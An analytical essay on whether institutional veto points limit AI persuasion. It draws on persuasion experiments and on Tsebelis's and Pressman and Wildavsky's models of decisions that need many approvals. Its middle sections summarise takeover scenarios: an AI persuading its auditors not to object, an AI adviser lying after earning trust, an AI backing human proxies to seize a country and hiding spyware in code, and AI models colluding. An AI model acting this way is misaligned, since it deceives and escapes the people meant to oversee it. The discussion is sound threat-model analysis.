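# Institutional Veto Points and the Real-World Limits of AI Persuasion

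## What persuasive AI is feared to achieve, and what a veto point is

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Researchers measure its strength as a *persuasion effect*, which is the change in an attitude or action that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group and usually given in percentage points. A *veto point*, a term from the study of political institutions, is a stage in a decision process at which someone can stop a proposal. If a machine can persuade individuals better than any human can, how much does that gain the machine, or whoever runs it, when most large changes need the consent of many separate bodies?

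AI can already persuade people better than human experts can in typed conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted political attitudes more than champion debaters did and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. How much this advantage matters outside a study is much less clear.

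### The fears

In a much-quoted forecast in October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", but did not specify them (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*).

Two years later Altman was more specific in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He described a model that much of the world talks to, which keeps learning from the world and, without anyone intending it, nudges everyone toward some belief. He called this AI taking over the world "accidentally". Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and he worries about this less than many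 of his friends do.

In other versions of the fear, someone uses persuasive AI deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that campaigns, lobbying firms and fundraisers with the best AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more gifted advocates, and that scammers would need fewer human workers. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, drew the broadest conclusion from their results, that "those who control AI can change society". He also quoted the study's more hopeful suggestion that cheap persuasion might help small charities, grassroots activists and people in court without a lawyer compete with richer opponents.

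In the most ambitious version, the AI itself is the planner. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI that picks several human proxies, backs those who make progress and helps them take over a country. The essay argues that such a proxy could order people to build whatever the AI needs, just as twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure. It grew out of an argument with a friend, who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people, unlike a hacked computer, notice a new trick, adapt to it and push back.

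*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, also from LessWrong, describes a less dramatic scenario. A busy politician has an AI adviser that is nearly always right. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Now it tells her that a longtime human adviser is working against her. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to support this, but the AI influenced those too. She drops the human adviser. This scenario is more plausible than a mass conversion because nobody has to believe anything outlandish. But it assumes that AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and that the government has taken no precautions.

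Regulators and companies have written milder forms of these fears into their rules. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks. Its definition covers the targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) reproduces this definition but criticizes it as too vague about elections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory warning level for models that could systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm as a result. Google argues against very costly security measures for this risk because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. Institutions that can block decisions are an obvious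 candidate for such a defense.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by independent experts, distinguishes manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness, from rational persuasion, which works through honest argument. It adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them. "Persuasion" here covers both, because a permitting board can turn down an honest case as easily as a dishonest one.

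### Who can say no

In an invented but ordinary case, a company wants to build a high-voltage power line across a farming region. The legislature has to pass a law that opens a strip of public land to the route. A five-member utility commission has to certify that the region needs the line. Several hundred landowners have to sell the right to cross their fields. Then an opponent sues, and a judge has to decide whether the commission followed the law.

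The *status quo* is what stays in force if no agreement is reached, in this case a region without the line, and nobody has to vote for it. A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of government on this concept in a 2002 book. The legislature and the commission are both veto players. A single veto player can contain several veto points. In the legislature, for example, the bill could fail in a committee or on the floor of either chamber.

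A *gatekeeper* is the individual who decides at a veto point, such as a committee chair, a commissioner, or a judge. Anyone hoping to succeed by persuasion would need to talk to gatekeepers, because it is people, not institutions, who read messages and change their minds. A *clearance* is one approval that the project must obtain before it can continue. The company's lawyers would list the law and the certificate first, followed by several hundred signed land agreements.

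Vetoes are hard to count because the power to refuse on paper can differ from the power to refuse in practice. If the law lets a company force a farmer to sell at a fair price, the farmer can only cause delay and expense by refusing. The US president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override the veto. Every act of Parliament needs the British monarch's assent, but in practice the monarch never refuses. Courts complicate the count further because a judge becomes a gatekeeper only when somebody sues, so a determined opponent can add a veto point that nobody had counted. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the term *vetocracy* for a system in which so many actors can block decisions that collective decision-making stalls.

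The things people fear AI might obtain through persuasion differ greatly in how many veto points they involve. Money is the easiest to obtain, because a donor needs nobody's permission to give away her own savings, and neither does a scam victim, unless a bank steps in. A voter also decides alone, but winning an office takes a great many votes. Infrastructure involves the most veto points, with a list of clearances like the power company's or longer. Evidence that AI can raise donations therefore concerns the case with the fewest veto points.

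### From a conversation to an outcome

Five steps connect a persuasive message to a change in the world: the persuader reaches a person, the person changes their mind, the person acts on it, a gatekeeper decides, and somebody carries out the decision. Different kinds of evidence bear on each step.

| Link | In the power-line case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Residents open a chat with the company's AI | Costs of distribution; records of influence operations |
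| Change of mind | Some of them come to favor the line | Randomized experiments with a control group |
| Action | Some of those write to the commission or sell their land rights | Experiments that count donations or signatures |
| Gatekeeper's decision | The commissioners vote; the judge rules | Legal rules on what may count; studies of opinion, lobbying and policy; AI-written campaigns aimed at officials |
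| Execution | Crews put up the towers | Statistics on large projects; project histories |

A example with made-up numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose the region has 100,000 adults and the company's AI talks to 10,000 of them. If the conversations raise support for the line by ten percentage points, the company gains 1,000 supporters. If one in twenty of these writes to the commission, the commissioners receive fifty letters. An AI twice as persuasive would produce a hundred. That would be a real gain for the company, but the decision would still belong to the five commissioners, who may or may not care about letters.

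There is far more evidence on the second link than on the others. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk with an AI, and rate it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites many such studies but finds much less evidence from outside the laboratory. When AI companies investigated influence operations that had used their own systems, they found little sign that people widely shared the material, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Such low counts are only slightly reassuring, because they miss content that nobody recognized as AI-generated. The report gives stronger reasons to expect smaller effects in real life: distributing a message often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose from a wrong belief outside a study, and they may also hear opposing arguments.

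The experiments that measure action involve small stakes. The donors in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus. The size of the effect on that decision is a poor guide to its size when a farmer is deciding whether to sign a permanent right of way across his land.

Direct evidence about gatekeepers is even scarcer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written by people. This comes close to direct evidence because whoever received the complaints had the power to refuse them. But the conditions favored the persuader, since the sum at stake was probably modest and no opponent argued the other side. A commissioner who rules on a power line hears from both sides and has to give reasons that will stand up in court.

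There is little evidence about AI for the last link. The available evidence is a long record of projects that human promoters argued for, some of which won approval and then ran late, went over budget or were never finished. This record shows how much can go wrong after everyone has approved a project, but it is not direct evidence of how a much better persuader would have fared.

A persuader doesn't have to start at the top of the table. The European code's definition names two kinds of target, which correspond to two routes. A persuader can try to change the minds of enough members of the public that they put pressure on the people who decide, or can go directly to a gatekeeper, as the AI adviser in the politician's office does, and avoid the losses along the way. Nearly all the experiments tested members of the public, so they provide more evidence about the public route.

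### Building, blocking and gaining control

How much a veto point hinders a persuader depends on what the persuader wants, and three goals need separating.

*Building* means getting something new, such as a power line, a data center, a law, or a government contract. The builder needs every required clearance, and one firm refusal can make all the earlier clearances useless. Even a very persuasive builder may therefore fail often when many clearances are required.

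*Blocking* means keeping the status quo, and the same institutions make this easier for the persuader. The neighbors who dislike the power line need to win over only one of the legislature, the commission and the judge. Sometimes a delay is enough, if the company runs out of money while it waits. In a vetocracy, a persuasive AI could therefore be far more useful for stopping things than for building them. In AI policy, anyone who wants no new rules is a blocker, whether a company or conceivably an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might sway the people whose job is to audit it. If such a system stays in service unless its auditors object, it only has to persuade them not to object.

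*Gaining control* means deciding who the gatekeepers are, or what they all hear, so that the persuader no longer has to win each decision separately. A persuader might get allies elected and have them appoint the commissioners. It might become the adviser that every office relies on. Or it might back a leader strong enough to override the other bodies, which is the route in *Slightly super persuasion will do*. Veto points protect only as long as the people at them judge independently, and five commissioners who all get their view of the evidence from the same AI model are in effect one gatekeeper.

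A persuader seeking control also needs clearances, since they must win elections and get appointments confirmed, and courts may object. These clearances tend to be fewer than a builder faces over a career of projects, and the prize for passing them is much larger. The power company would have to return to the commission for approval of its next line, whereas a persuader who had chosen the commissioners would have little need to persuade them.

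## The case that institutions limit persuasion, and the case that they do not

Writers who disagree about how much power persuasive AI would bring are often imagining persuaders with different goals. Those who expect people and institutions to contain it mostly picture a persuader who has to move a whole public or get past many layers of control. Their critics picture someone who wants control and needs to persuade only a few people to get it. A third group thinks mainly about persuaders who want to block decisions.

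### Why persuasion might not bring power

The best-known argument that institutions limit persuasion comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today hardly differ in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not, because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that power has to grow along with them. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that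 anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent such a system from gaining power.

Persuasion is an obvious threat to this plan, because a system that could talk people into anything could talk them into handing over power. Their answer is that persuasion has a ceiling. In a few tasks, such as chess, human limitations are so severe that machines far outperform people. In others, they think, chance plays such a large part that skilled people already do about as well as anyone could. They call the failures that no amount of skill can prevent "irreducible error", and they expect a lot of it in forecasting and persuasion. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading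 people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest is important. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize an earlier evaluation of AI models in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so this test shows little about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. For the same reason, the finding that AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers does not refute the prediction. But it weakens the argument behind the prediction, because it shows that skilled humans were well below the limit in at least one kind of persuasion.

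The prediction is also vague about patience, which may be one of an AI's main advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. If a chatbot wore someone down by talking to them every evening for a year, it isn't clear whether that would count against the prediction.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that human performance cannot show whether a limit is specific to humans or irreducible. Protein structure prediction had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. In chess, Garry Kasparov argued for years after losing to a computer that a human and a computer together would beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing left to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed is decisive, but speed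 does not explain the protein result. The blogger also cites a projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not falsify the prediction about forecasting, but continuing to improve beyond them would. The prediction about persuasion would then look weaker too, because both predictions come from the same idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations do not give a new system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical work, and that existing controls, from financial checks to safety regulation, add several layers of protection. This institutional argument could hold even if AI became far more persuasive than any human, provided that it did not also persuade the people who run the controls. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Among the remaining risks, they worry more about people and companies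 using AI to concentrate power than about AI taking power.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reach a similar conclusion from research on elections. They argue that many voters acquire a party loyalty early in life and interpret political news through it. Campaigns spend heavily to persuade voters, more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle alone, but the measured effects are small. A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections estimated an average effect of zero on the choice of candidate. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero.

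Commercial advertisers don't do much better. A 1% increase in ad spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%. Simon and Altay think this is because messages rarely move people when they conflict with people's desires, values or incentives. Telling smokers to quit, for example, achieves little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. A message also has to reach people who already have far too much to read and watch. Simon and Altay point out that AI did not upend the 2024 elections, and they doubt that it will upend elections in the coming years.

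This is strong evidence about ordinary campaigning, but canvassers and advertisements get very little of anyone's time, while a chatbot can argue for an hour and answer each objection. In a later article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon grants that the most advanced models are persuasive, mostly because they can produce strong arguments full of information. He adds that researchers paid the participants in a leading study to talk to the AI. Outside a study, people may not bother to talk to one, or may discount what it tells them, as they discount politicians they dislike.

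The larger limitation is that Simon and Altay write about electorates. Their reasons apply less well to a legislator who asks an AI for a briefing, because she has already given it her attention and probably has no fixed view on the details of a utility bill.

The friend whose views prompted *Slightly super persuasion will do* had a more general reason for doubt, which was that power may work like an efficient financial market, where traders have already taken the easy profits. If so, ambitious people would already have found any easy method of talking their way into power, and their rivals would have learned to counter it. A new persuasive technique would then give its first users a head start that shrinks as others copy it or grow suspicious.

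One commenter on the essay took this idea further, arguing that seeking power over others is a zero-sum contest, so if AI made everyone equally persuasive, more people would compete and power might become more evenly spread. Another commenter imagined a small oligarchy that owns the most expensive machinery ever built and uses it to rule everyone else. Which of them is right depends on whether rivals get comparable AI soon enough to respond.

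### A few people in the right places

The essayist replies to the friend that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each gained control of a large country, and that an AI could help a person do it again. Even if dictators had to work within political and economic constraints, the essayist argues, they still had all the power an AI would need, since Stalin got the atomic bomb.

A more serious objection is that Lenin succeeded through luck, since he spent years failing before war gave him his chance. The essayist argues that an AI could also fail for years and would not lack for crises, because AI itself might cause mass unemployment. Lenin and Hitler both wrote down their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests to the essayist that they did more than seize a lucky moment. Most people with such ambitions fail, which is why the plan is to back several proxies at once. The essayist predicts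 that a balance of power that holds in ordinary years will give way to a sufficiently skilled operator in a crisis.

The historical examples do not fully support this argument. All three leaders were persuasive, but they also commanded armed men, so their careers do not show how far persuasion alone would have taken them. Backing many proxies also helps only if the failures do little damage. A disappointed proxy who gave the chat logs to a newspaper could warn the public about all the others, which is the kind of pushback the friend expects.

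Finding recruits may also be harder than the essayist suggests. The essayist notes that religions have trouble converting adults and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or official adoption. The essay's main evidence that recruits exist is "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which people become deluded during long conversations with a chatbot. Some of these people have damaged their own lives on behalf of a chatbot's persona. These cases are alarming, but people in that state are unlikely to hold senior government posts.

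A commenter described a more plausible group, in which a likable AI that need not be especially clever attracts a handful of capable people who would not otherwise have worked together. They trust one another because they all trust the AI, and together they get a politician to use it or discredit someone who wants to restrict it. The AI serves as a rallying point rather than a mastermind, and the commenter noted that many human leaders play the same role.

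The essayist's strongest point is that a persuader may need only a few people. The heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, and the essayist thinks they would be unusually easy to win over, because they expect good things from AI and are fond of what they have helped to create. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, and their chat products reach almost a billion people. An AI that controlled such a company could spread spyware through the code and look for more recruits through the chats. If that is right, evidence that electorates are hard to sway matters little. But chief executives answer to boards, and a plan to hide spyware in a popular product would have to get past engineers and security staff, unless AI had taken over their work as well.

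Another commenter asked what such an AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to keep civilization running. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace human workers, and only then take over. Under that plan, even an AI that began by seeking control would have to get factories and power plants built on an enormous scale, and it would need all the usual clearances unless it already had enough control to override them.

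### Leaders who defer to good advice

The essay that imagined a busy politician and her AI adviser makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a crisis or a dictator. It argues that officials will use AI because it is useful, and that those who follow its advice will do better than those who stop to question it. The same system will also summarize documents for them and choose what they see, including the evidence against its own claims. If it lies after a long run of good advice, the lie will look like the many surprising things it got right. Officials would keep their legal power to say no, but they would use it mostly when the AI advised them to.

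This turns one of Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards into a weakness. They are reassured that a system has to prove itself in small matters before anyone trusts it with large ones, but the politician in the story believes the lie because of the system's good record. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider that an AI might behave well only until it has enough power. They regard this as an important engineering problem, but one that developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and using other AI to detect deception.

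One commenter on the adviser essay replied that governments already deal with human technical advisers who are often untrustworthy. These advisers exaggerate the threats their own field studies, some have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. They have quite a bit of influence, but they don't rule, and the problem has not been deadly to democracies. The commenter expected the same of AI advisers, unless events became so confusing that leaders could no longer understand their choices even with help from rival advisers.

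The essay's author replied that a human adviser has trouble reaching many decision makers, who still do nearly all the important thinking themselves, whereas an AI could advise a great many officials at once and do much of their thinking for them. The commenter agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for it. The commenter saw the problem as how to make AI advisers that deserve the trust they will get.

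The comparison with human advisers is reassuring mainly because officials have many advisers who disagree. A minister can hear from the treasury, the army and her own party, each with a motive to expose the others' mistakes. Competing AI models might also expose one another's mistakes. The adviser essay says this could help but treats it as uncertain, because the models might collude or the official might never see the correction.

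### Persuasion turned to obstruction

The third view is mostly about which way institutions push persuasion, and it can be true whether AI is very persuasive or only slightly so. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, shows how this works inside the US government. A federal law gives software teams a menu of about 300 security measures. Teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their project, but they routinely have to implement all 300, which can add months or years. Several layers of officials also have to approve a launch, even for a simple website. A team might convince its own supervisor that some measures are irrelevant, but each official further up knows less about the work and has less reason to take the team's word. Compliance officers have strong incentives to insist on everything. Pahlka calls the result a vetocracy, in which the less risky option wins if there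 is "only one thumbs-down".

Better arguments would not help that team much, because the officials delaying it are responding to incentives. An equally good argument for caution would be more likely to succeed, since it would give them another reason to do what they are already inclined to do.

Large construction projects have the same problem on a bigger scale. A new energy project has to win dozens of approvals and keep them all until it is finished, as an article in Lawfare points out, and it can lose one if the political mood changes. Delay also helps objectors. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, puts the average US environmental review at more than four years, and a lawsuit adds more time even if the project's opponents lose. Officials may also listen more closely to objections than to support. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports research by the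 political scientist Alexander Sahn, who found that comments against new development were twice as effective as comments in favor. This was true even in San Francisco, which has many well-funded nonprofits that support affordable housing.

AI adds to this by making objections easy to write, while officials still read at human speed. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly uses the term "process shock" for what happens when a system designed for submissions that took people effort suddenly has to handle submissions that took none. Campaigners have already used AI to help defeat an air-quality rule, and residents have used it to object to building plans. Experts quoted in eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* fear that such objections will slow a planning system that AI was supposed to speed up.

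If this view is right, more persuasive AI will lead to more refusals and longer delays, which will mostly benefit whoever prefers the status quo. Persuasion would then have a large effect, contrary to the argument that institutions limit it, but the result would look like paralysis rather than a takeover.

Institutions can respond, however. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), some organizations have temporarily stopped accepting submissions, and some courts use AI to sort their cases. A planning office that can reduce ten thousand similar letters to the three points they make is less vulnerable to them. But if it stops accepting letters, it also shuts out residents with real complaints.

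Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes a more radical solution in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining cost nothing, a developer and the neighbors could agree on a payment that left everyone better off, or find out that no such payment exists. In reality, hundreds of people can't easily find one another, state their terms and enforce a deal. Krier thinks personal AI agents could do this for them.

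Any neighbor could still hold out for an absurd sum, so Krier suggests that the neighbors pool their demands. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software combines these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who exaggerates risks having the offer rejected and getting nothing. People who habitually name extreme prices would pay a regular fee based on the price they claim. A group could still block a project, but it would have to compensate those who lost by it, such as people facing higher rents.

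This might work for landowners and neighbors, who can legitimately accept money, but it would not work for judges or commissioners, who can't sell their decisions. Governments would also have to adopt the scheme over the objections of homeowners who can now block a project without paying anyone. Krier concedes that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

### Where the three views part

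The disagreement is partly about how many people a persuader has to win over. Simon and Altay have millions of voters in mind, while *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that a few executives might be enough. In the obstruction view, the number depends on whether the persuader wants to build or to block. These claims are compatible because they concern different goals, so each goal needs its own count. That count should include people the scenarios tend to omit, such as the staff who would have to carry out a captured executive's orders.

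How independently gatekeepers judge also matters. The friend's efficient market depends on different people noticing a trick and reacting to it in their own ways, and the comforting comparison with human advisers depends on advisers who disagree. Both would weaken if most offices relied on the same few AI models. Equal access to those models would not solve the problem. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a warning from Hackenburg and colleagues that when both sides have the best AI, power may go to the companies that supply it, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. Researchers could now measure how many different models officials consult and how often those models contradict one another.

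The views also differ on whether vetoes can be removed. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on existing controls staying in place and would like governments to strengthen them. *Slightly super persuasion will do* expects a leader to override them in a crisis, and governments have sometimes suspended them through emergency powers. They could also weaken without anyone attacking them. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that institutions stay strong because people inside them take intellectual risks and challenge one another, and that AI gradually reduces both. Simon similarly worries that governments and the news media will lose public trust by using AI carelessly. He worries more about elected leaders with authoritarian instincts who already violate legal checks with little resistance. On this point his view is closer to that of *Slightly super persuasion will do* than their conclusions suggest,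 because both warn of leaders who can ignore institutions. But Simon doubts that persuasive AI will have much to do with such leaders' rise.

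## Models of decisions that need many approvals

Whether a persuader succeeds depends on how many people they have to win over, who those people are, and how their decisions combine. Political scientists have two simple models of such decisions. George Tsebelis gives each veto player a favorite policy and works out which proposals they would all accept. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky assign each approval a probability and multiply the probabilities. Both models predate chatbots by decades and neither includes a persuader, but one is easy to add.

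### Which proposals can pass

Suppose the argument over the power line is about its size, in units of 100 megawatts. The status quo is 0, meaning no line. Three veto players have to agree: the utility commission, which prefers a size of 1, the legislature, which prefers 4, and the governor, who prefers 6. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, assumes that players care only about how close a proposal is to their favorite.

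The status quo is 1 unit from the commission's favorite, so the commission will accept any size less than 1 unit from that favorite, or between 0 and 2. It would rather have no line than a line of size 3. By the same reasoning, the legislature accepts any size between 0 and 8, and the governor any size between 0 and 12. All three accept only sizes between 0 and 2. This range is the *winset*, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo.

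A persuader who wants the biggest line possible talks to the governor, whose favorite rises from 6 to 10. The governor would now accept a line of almost 20, but the winset still ends at 2 because the commission would reject anything larger. If the persuader instead moves the commission's favorite from 1 to 2, the winset doubles and runs from 0 to 4. Moving the commission's favorite to 4 would extend the winset to 8. Moving it further would gain nothing, because the legislature would reject a larger line.

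When all the players want to move policy in the same direction, the winset (the policies they all prefer to the status quo) extends twice as far from the status quo as the policy favored by the player who wants the least change. A persuader could therefore convince every other player to want more change without enlarging the winset.

Someone who wants to block a change has an easier task. Suppose a new law gives the county board a veto, and the board's favorite size is -1 because it wants to take down some of the county's existing wires. The board accepts only sizes between -2 and 0. The other three reject all of those sizes, so the winset is now empty even though nobody has changed their mind.

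### When a change of mind changes nothing

Tsebelis proved that adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because any proposal that satisfies four players also satisfies the first three. He also showed that the winset never grows, and usually shrinks, as two players move farther apart along a line.

But an extra player doesn't always make change harder. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that a player whose preferred policy lies between those of two others makes no difference, because that player likes every change the other two both like. He calls such a player "absorbed". In the power-line case, the commission and the governor absorb the legislature, at 4. Counting the agencies on an organization chart can therefore exaggerate how hard change is, since ten agencies that want the same thing restrict a persuader no more than one does. Tsebelis's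 example is the French president, who hardly matters as a veto player when the majority in parliament is from the same side. When the majority was from the other side, President Mitterrand refused to sign its ordinances, and it had to pass them as ordinary laws instead.

The position of the status quo also matters. If the region already has a line of size 3, the commission would like a smaller one and the governor a bigger one, so they cannot agree on any change. The same is true of any status quo between 1 and 6. To get a line bigger than 3, the persuader has to move the commission past 3. Moving it from 1 to 2.9 would have no effect on the line, even though an experiment that asked the commissioners for their views before and after would clearly show a big change of opinion.

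Tsebelis gives a similar example with two issues instead of one. The status quo holds when one of three players changes position, but change becomes possible when someone with quite different views replaces that player. He warns that the result would differ with more than two issues. Still, the example suggests why a persuader might do better to replace an officeholder than to change the officeholder's mind.

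Most veto players are groups, so a persuader has more people to work on. Suppose the five commissioners' preferred positions are -2, 0, 1, 3 and 5. Under majority rule, the commission behaves like its middle member, the one at 1. The persuader gains nothing by working on the commissioner at 5, but moving the one at 0 to 2 shifts the middle position to 2, and the commission will then accept a line twice as big. If the rules require four votes out of five, the commissioner at 0 decides instead, and no line can pass because that commissioner likes the status quo best.

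Absences can have the same effect as a stricter voting rule. Under some procedures, the European Parliament can propose amendments only with a majority of all its members, including absent ones. If a third of them stay away, three-quarters of those present have to vote yes. A blocker can therefore succeed by persuading enough supporters to miss the vote, without turning them into opponents.

When a group decides more than one issue at once, it also has some slack that a single person lacks, because different majorities can form for different deals. Tsebelis measures this slack with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of members on each side, counting members on the line toward both sides. If the yolk has radius *r* and its center is a distance *d* from the status quo, everything the group could approve lies within *d* + 2*r* of that center. For a single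 person, *r* is zero. A divided group has a bigger yolk than a united one, so a persuader has more possible deals to find. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in Congress while smaller changes later passed. However, the yolk is usually small and tends to shrink as a group gains members, so the slack rarely allows a large change.

### Who proposes, and who interprets

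The winset contains everything that could pass. *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter in a textbook on formal models of politics, points out that predicting what will pass also requires knowing who makes the proposal and who can only respond to it. In the original power-line case, where the winset runs from 0 to 2, a commission that writes the proposal will ask for its favorite, 1, and get it. If the governor writes the proposal, it will be just under 2, and the commission will reluctantly accept. The line is then nearly twice as large, though no one has changed their mind. An AI that helps to draft proposals could therefore matter more than one that argues for them afterward.

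In this model, having many vetoes can help a persuader who works through the courts. If the politicians' favorite policies are at 1, 4 and 6, they cannot agree to change any policy between 1 and 6. A court that interprets an ordinary law can therefore choose any policy in that range, and the politicians will not be able to overturn it. Tsebelis thinks this is why the US Supreme Court has been able to change so much. If someone convinced a judge to make a change that vetoes had blocked in the legislature, the same vetoes would then protect the ruling, though a higher court could still reverse it.

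Some evidence supports the model. In 1987 the European Community's governments stopped deciding everything unanimously and began to use qualified majority votes, which no single government could veto. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. The American evidence is less clear. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many major laws when the two parties shared control of government as when one party controlled it. Tsebelis replies that major bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they nearly always need support from both parties. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the result was known, and it shows how easily someone can miscount the veto players.

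Tsebelis also leaves out impatience, and he acknowledges that this limits his model. Britain's House of Lords cannot veto most laws, so it has no influence in the model, but it has killed bills by delaying them until an election. An institution that can only delay decisions may be stronger than the model implies.

### Multiplying the odds

In Tsebelis's model, anyone who knows what the players want knows what they will accept. The promoters of a real project seldom know that much, and officials also refuse things for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a missing form. Pressman and Wildavsky's model allows for this by giving each clearance a probability of being granted. Their 1973 book, *Implementation*, describes how a federal agency tried to create jobs in Oakland, California, and achieved far less than officials in Washington had hoped. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book,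 explains that they put most of the blame on "the complexity of joint action", meaning that too many participants had to give too many approvals.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances. If each has a 99% chance of being granted, and no decision affects another, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99^70, or just under 50%. At 95% each, it falls below 3%, and at 90%, it is less than one in a thousand. A project can therefore fail even if nearly everyone involved supports it.

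Suppose a project needs ten clearances and has an 80% chance of getting each one. Its chance of getting all ten is 11%. If a persuader raises the chance of one clearance to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 12%, which supports the view that institutions limit persuasion. But if an AI could work on every gatekeeper at once and raise all ten chances to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 35%, which supports the opposite view.

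The proportional gain is larger when more clearances are needed. With 70 clearances, raising the chance of approval at each from 80% to 90% would multiply the overall chance by almost four thousand. The overall chance would still be below one in a thousand, so the persuader would gain little in practice.

An AI that shifts attitudes by ten percentage points would not necessarily raise the chance of a clearance by ten points. Converting one commissioner would reverse a 3-2 majority against the line, but would not change the outcome if all five were opposed.

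When the odds differ from one clearance to the next, the persuader should start with the one most likely to be refused. Suppose nine clearances each have a 95% chance and the tenth has only a 20% chance, for an overall chance of about 13%. Raising the tenth to 30% lifts the overall chance to about 19%, while making one of the other nine certain leaves it at about 13%. The winset likewise implies that the least willing player matters most, though that player is probably also the hardest to persuade.

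Pressman and Wildavsky also noticed that the participants in Oakland had to maintain their agreements after reaching them. Suppose a project has all ten approvals, but each has a 2% chance of falling through in any year, perhaps because a new council takes over. After five years, the chance that the project still has all ten is only 36%, so the builder's persuader has to keep working after the last approval.

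### One refusal is enough

The same arithmetic helps someone trying to block a decision, who needs only one refusal. If the blocker has a 5% chance of getting a refusal at each of ten independent clearances, the chance of at least one refusal is 40%. If a better persuader raises the chance at each clearance to 10%, the overall chance rises to 65%.

Blockers can also concentrate their effort on one gatekeeper. Suppose a group of neighbors does this and raises the chance of refusal there from 5% to 50%. The chance of stopping the project rises from 40% to 68%. A builder who puts the same effort into making one approval certain raises the project's chance only from 60% to 63%. Blockers therefore have the greatest advantage when effort is scarce and each side can afford only one good lawyer. AI could reduce this advantage by letting the builder make a case to all ten gatekeepers with little effort,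 but some advantage would remain because the builder would still need all ten approvals.

All this assumes a refusal is final. If the builder can revise the application and file it again, one refusal only delays the project, though the delay may be enough for the blocker.

### Why anything gets approved at all

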